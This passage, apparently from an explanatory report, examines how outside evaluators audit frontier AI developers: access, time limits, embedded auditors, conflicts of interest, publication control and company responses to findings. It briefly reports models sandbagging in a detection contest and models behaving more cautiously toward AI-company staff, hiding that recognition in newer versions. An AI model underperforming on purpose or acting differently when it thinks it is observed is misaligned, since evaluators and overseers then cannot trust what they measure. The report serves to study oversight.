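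UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors in a filing that it might soon meet its threshold for AI self-improvement. The company also acknowledged that it had not always noticed promptly when development sped up. Within two months, it declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the next version of the filing, from 10 November, which based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

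Zinner notes that both can be true, since one document concerns a single model and the other the company's future research. The declaration gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a company will be more candid when candour has milder consequences, because under the old policy the same declaration might have led to a pause. But Anthropic was also about to go public, and companies have a legal reason to warn investors of risks. Someone who read only the system card would have thought the threshold had not been crossed, and would have missed the disclosure in the filing that the company expected to cross it and counted that as enough.

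Anthropic also grades itself on some of its safety goals. In February 2026 it committed to building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the outside hackers it rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, and removed it from the list two weeks later. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. Nothing suggests that the result is wrong, and the goal had a deadline and a definite standard of comparison. An outside reviewer could check the result by counting and grading the jailbreaks that each side found.

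### What outside evaluators get to see

An evaluator may only be able to send the model prompts and read its answers. With deeper access, she could examine the model's internal computations or train it further. Further training was the most effective way to expose sandbagging in Taylor and colleagues' contest. To check a company's claims about its research or its security, she also needs records of how staff use the model, reports of past incidents and permission to interview people.

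An outside auditor also needs enough time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of biology before the model's release. OpenAI had agreed to five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio's published disclosure is still useful because readers can see how little time SecureBio had for the tests.

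In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish what they found. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* collected objections from people who do such work. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. He also warned that auditors who share an office and after-work drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them.

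Working inside the company may change what an evaluator measures. The research organisation Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the models believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to employees of AI companies. An embedded evaluator who uses an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so the evaluator could not easily tell when a model had recognised her. She could send some of her prompts through ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers.

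### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Under version 3.0, Anthropic chooses the outside reviewers of its risk reports, in consultation with its board and the trust. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff, and their income must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Since April 2026 the trust has also had to approve the choice. These rules are stricter than those in Gujarat, where factories picked their own auditors, but Anthropic still selects the candidates to review its own reports.

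A review is compulsory only if a report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out so much that readers could not judge the risk. Anthropic defines such models by its threshold for AI research. If its current models are still below that threshold, as the Mythos 5.2 card concluded, the November declaration may not have made a review compulsory.

In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced the first embedded evaluation, by the consulting firm Accenture. NPR found that Accenture also had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. The two firms did not mention this possible conflict of interest in their press releases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement.

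METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a building with some of their staff, and some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who previously worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that such relationships are hard to avoid in a small field, because people with the necessary skills have usually crossed paths. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave nobody able to do the work. Paying evaluators from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment, would remove the financial tie but not the friendships or the need for access.

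### What they may publish

A company that controls publication can suppress an unfavourable audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns about exit clauses, which let a developer end an assessment so that the public learns only that a review took place. Outsiders would then see findings only from the audits that went well. The same selection inflates a leaderboard when developers publish only their best scores.

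METR obtained better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, a broader study. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it confidential information and let it publish without their approval. The published report still omits some context, and METR did not mark each omission. Amodei proposed that Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita at Newcastle University, replied that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

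The developer's rules on outside reviews offer a partial remedy. Reviewers see an almost complete report and may say publicly whether they think the omissions are justified and whether any of them bears on a disagreement with the company. Since July 2026, Anthropic must also disclose, in general terms, when it has removed something. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes sending the full findings to both the company and an oversight body, and publishing a statement of each evaluation's scope, result and limits. The oversight body could then notice if the public version hid something important.

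Published reports vary widely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods, and that, by some analyses, the quality of reporting has declined.

### What happens after an unfavourable finding

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. They classified 211 as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of these met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86 percent), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one led to binding action.

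Companies may have acted on some of the 86 percent of warnings counted as having no response, because Casper and his co-authors counted a response only if the company described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, and linked it to the finding. A developer that fixed a fault without saying so would count as not having responded. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a fix was made, and neither can the evaluator unless she is allowed to test the model again. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, most evaluators of AI models have no backing from a regulator that the developer has reason to fear.

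At the end of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary, and NPR read the accord as a sign that the government planned no regulation for now. The European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers use outside evaluators.

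Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators and that only a legal mandate would change this. Whether audit legislation such as Illinois's SB 315 would change it depends on the details. If a law required only that an audit take place, a company could comply by giving auditors four days of access through a chat window. Casper et al. compared AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that evaluators need formal rules for access, for the company's response and for checking that the company has fixed the problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for legislation and lists what the company has done voluntarily.

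### An outside finding about the pace of research

Outside audits have seldom clearly overturned a developer's own finding. In October 2026, according to thezvi, METR questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. Such an audit can improve the next report, but it would not have changed a decision about releasing the model.

The clearest possible example concerns AI research. Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the assessment, published in November, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. In September, Anthropic's own card had found no sustained doubling.

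The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because "nearly twice" is less than a doubling. They may also measure different things. A comparison of progress with and without AI's help corresponds to the 12 and 6 points in the invented example, and since July such a gap has not been enough to cross Anthropic's threshold. Even if an outside auditor measured the effect of AI perfectly, whether the result crossed the threshold would still depend on how the company had worded it.

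Anthropic declared the threshold met in the same month, but gave its own expectations as the reason. METR's work may have influenced that decision or only confirmed what Anthropic already believed. Dated records of the drafts METR shared with Anthropic, and of Anthropic's assessment before it saw them, would show which.

In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, during which it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Outsiders can at least check a waiting period against dates, if someone other than Anthropic can see when its staff start using the model.
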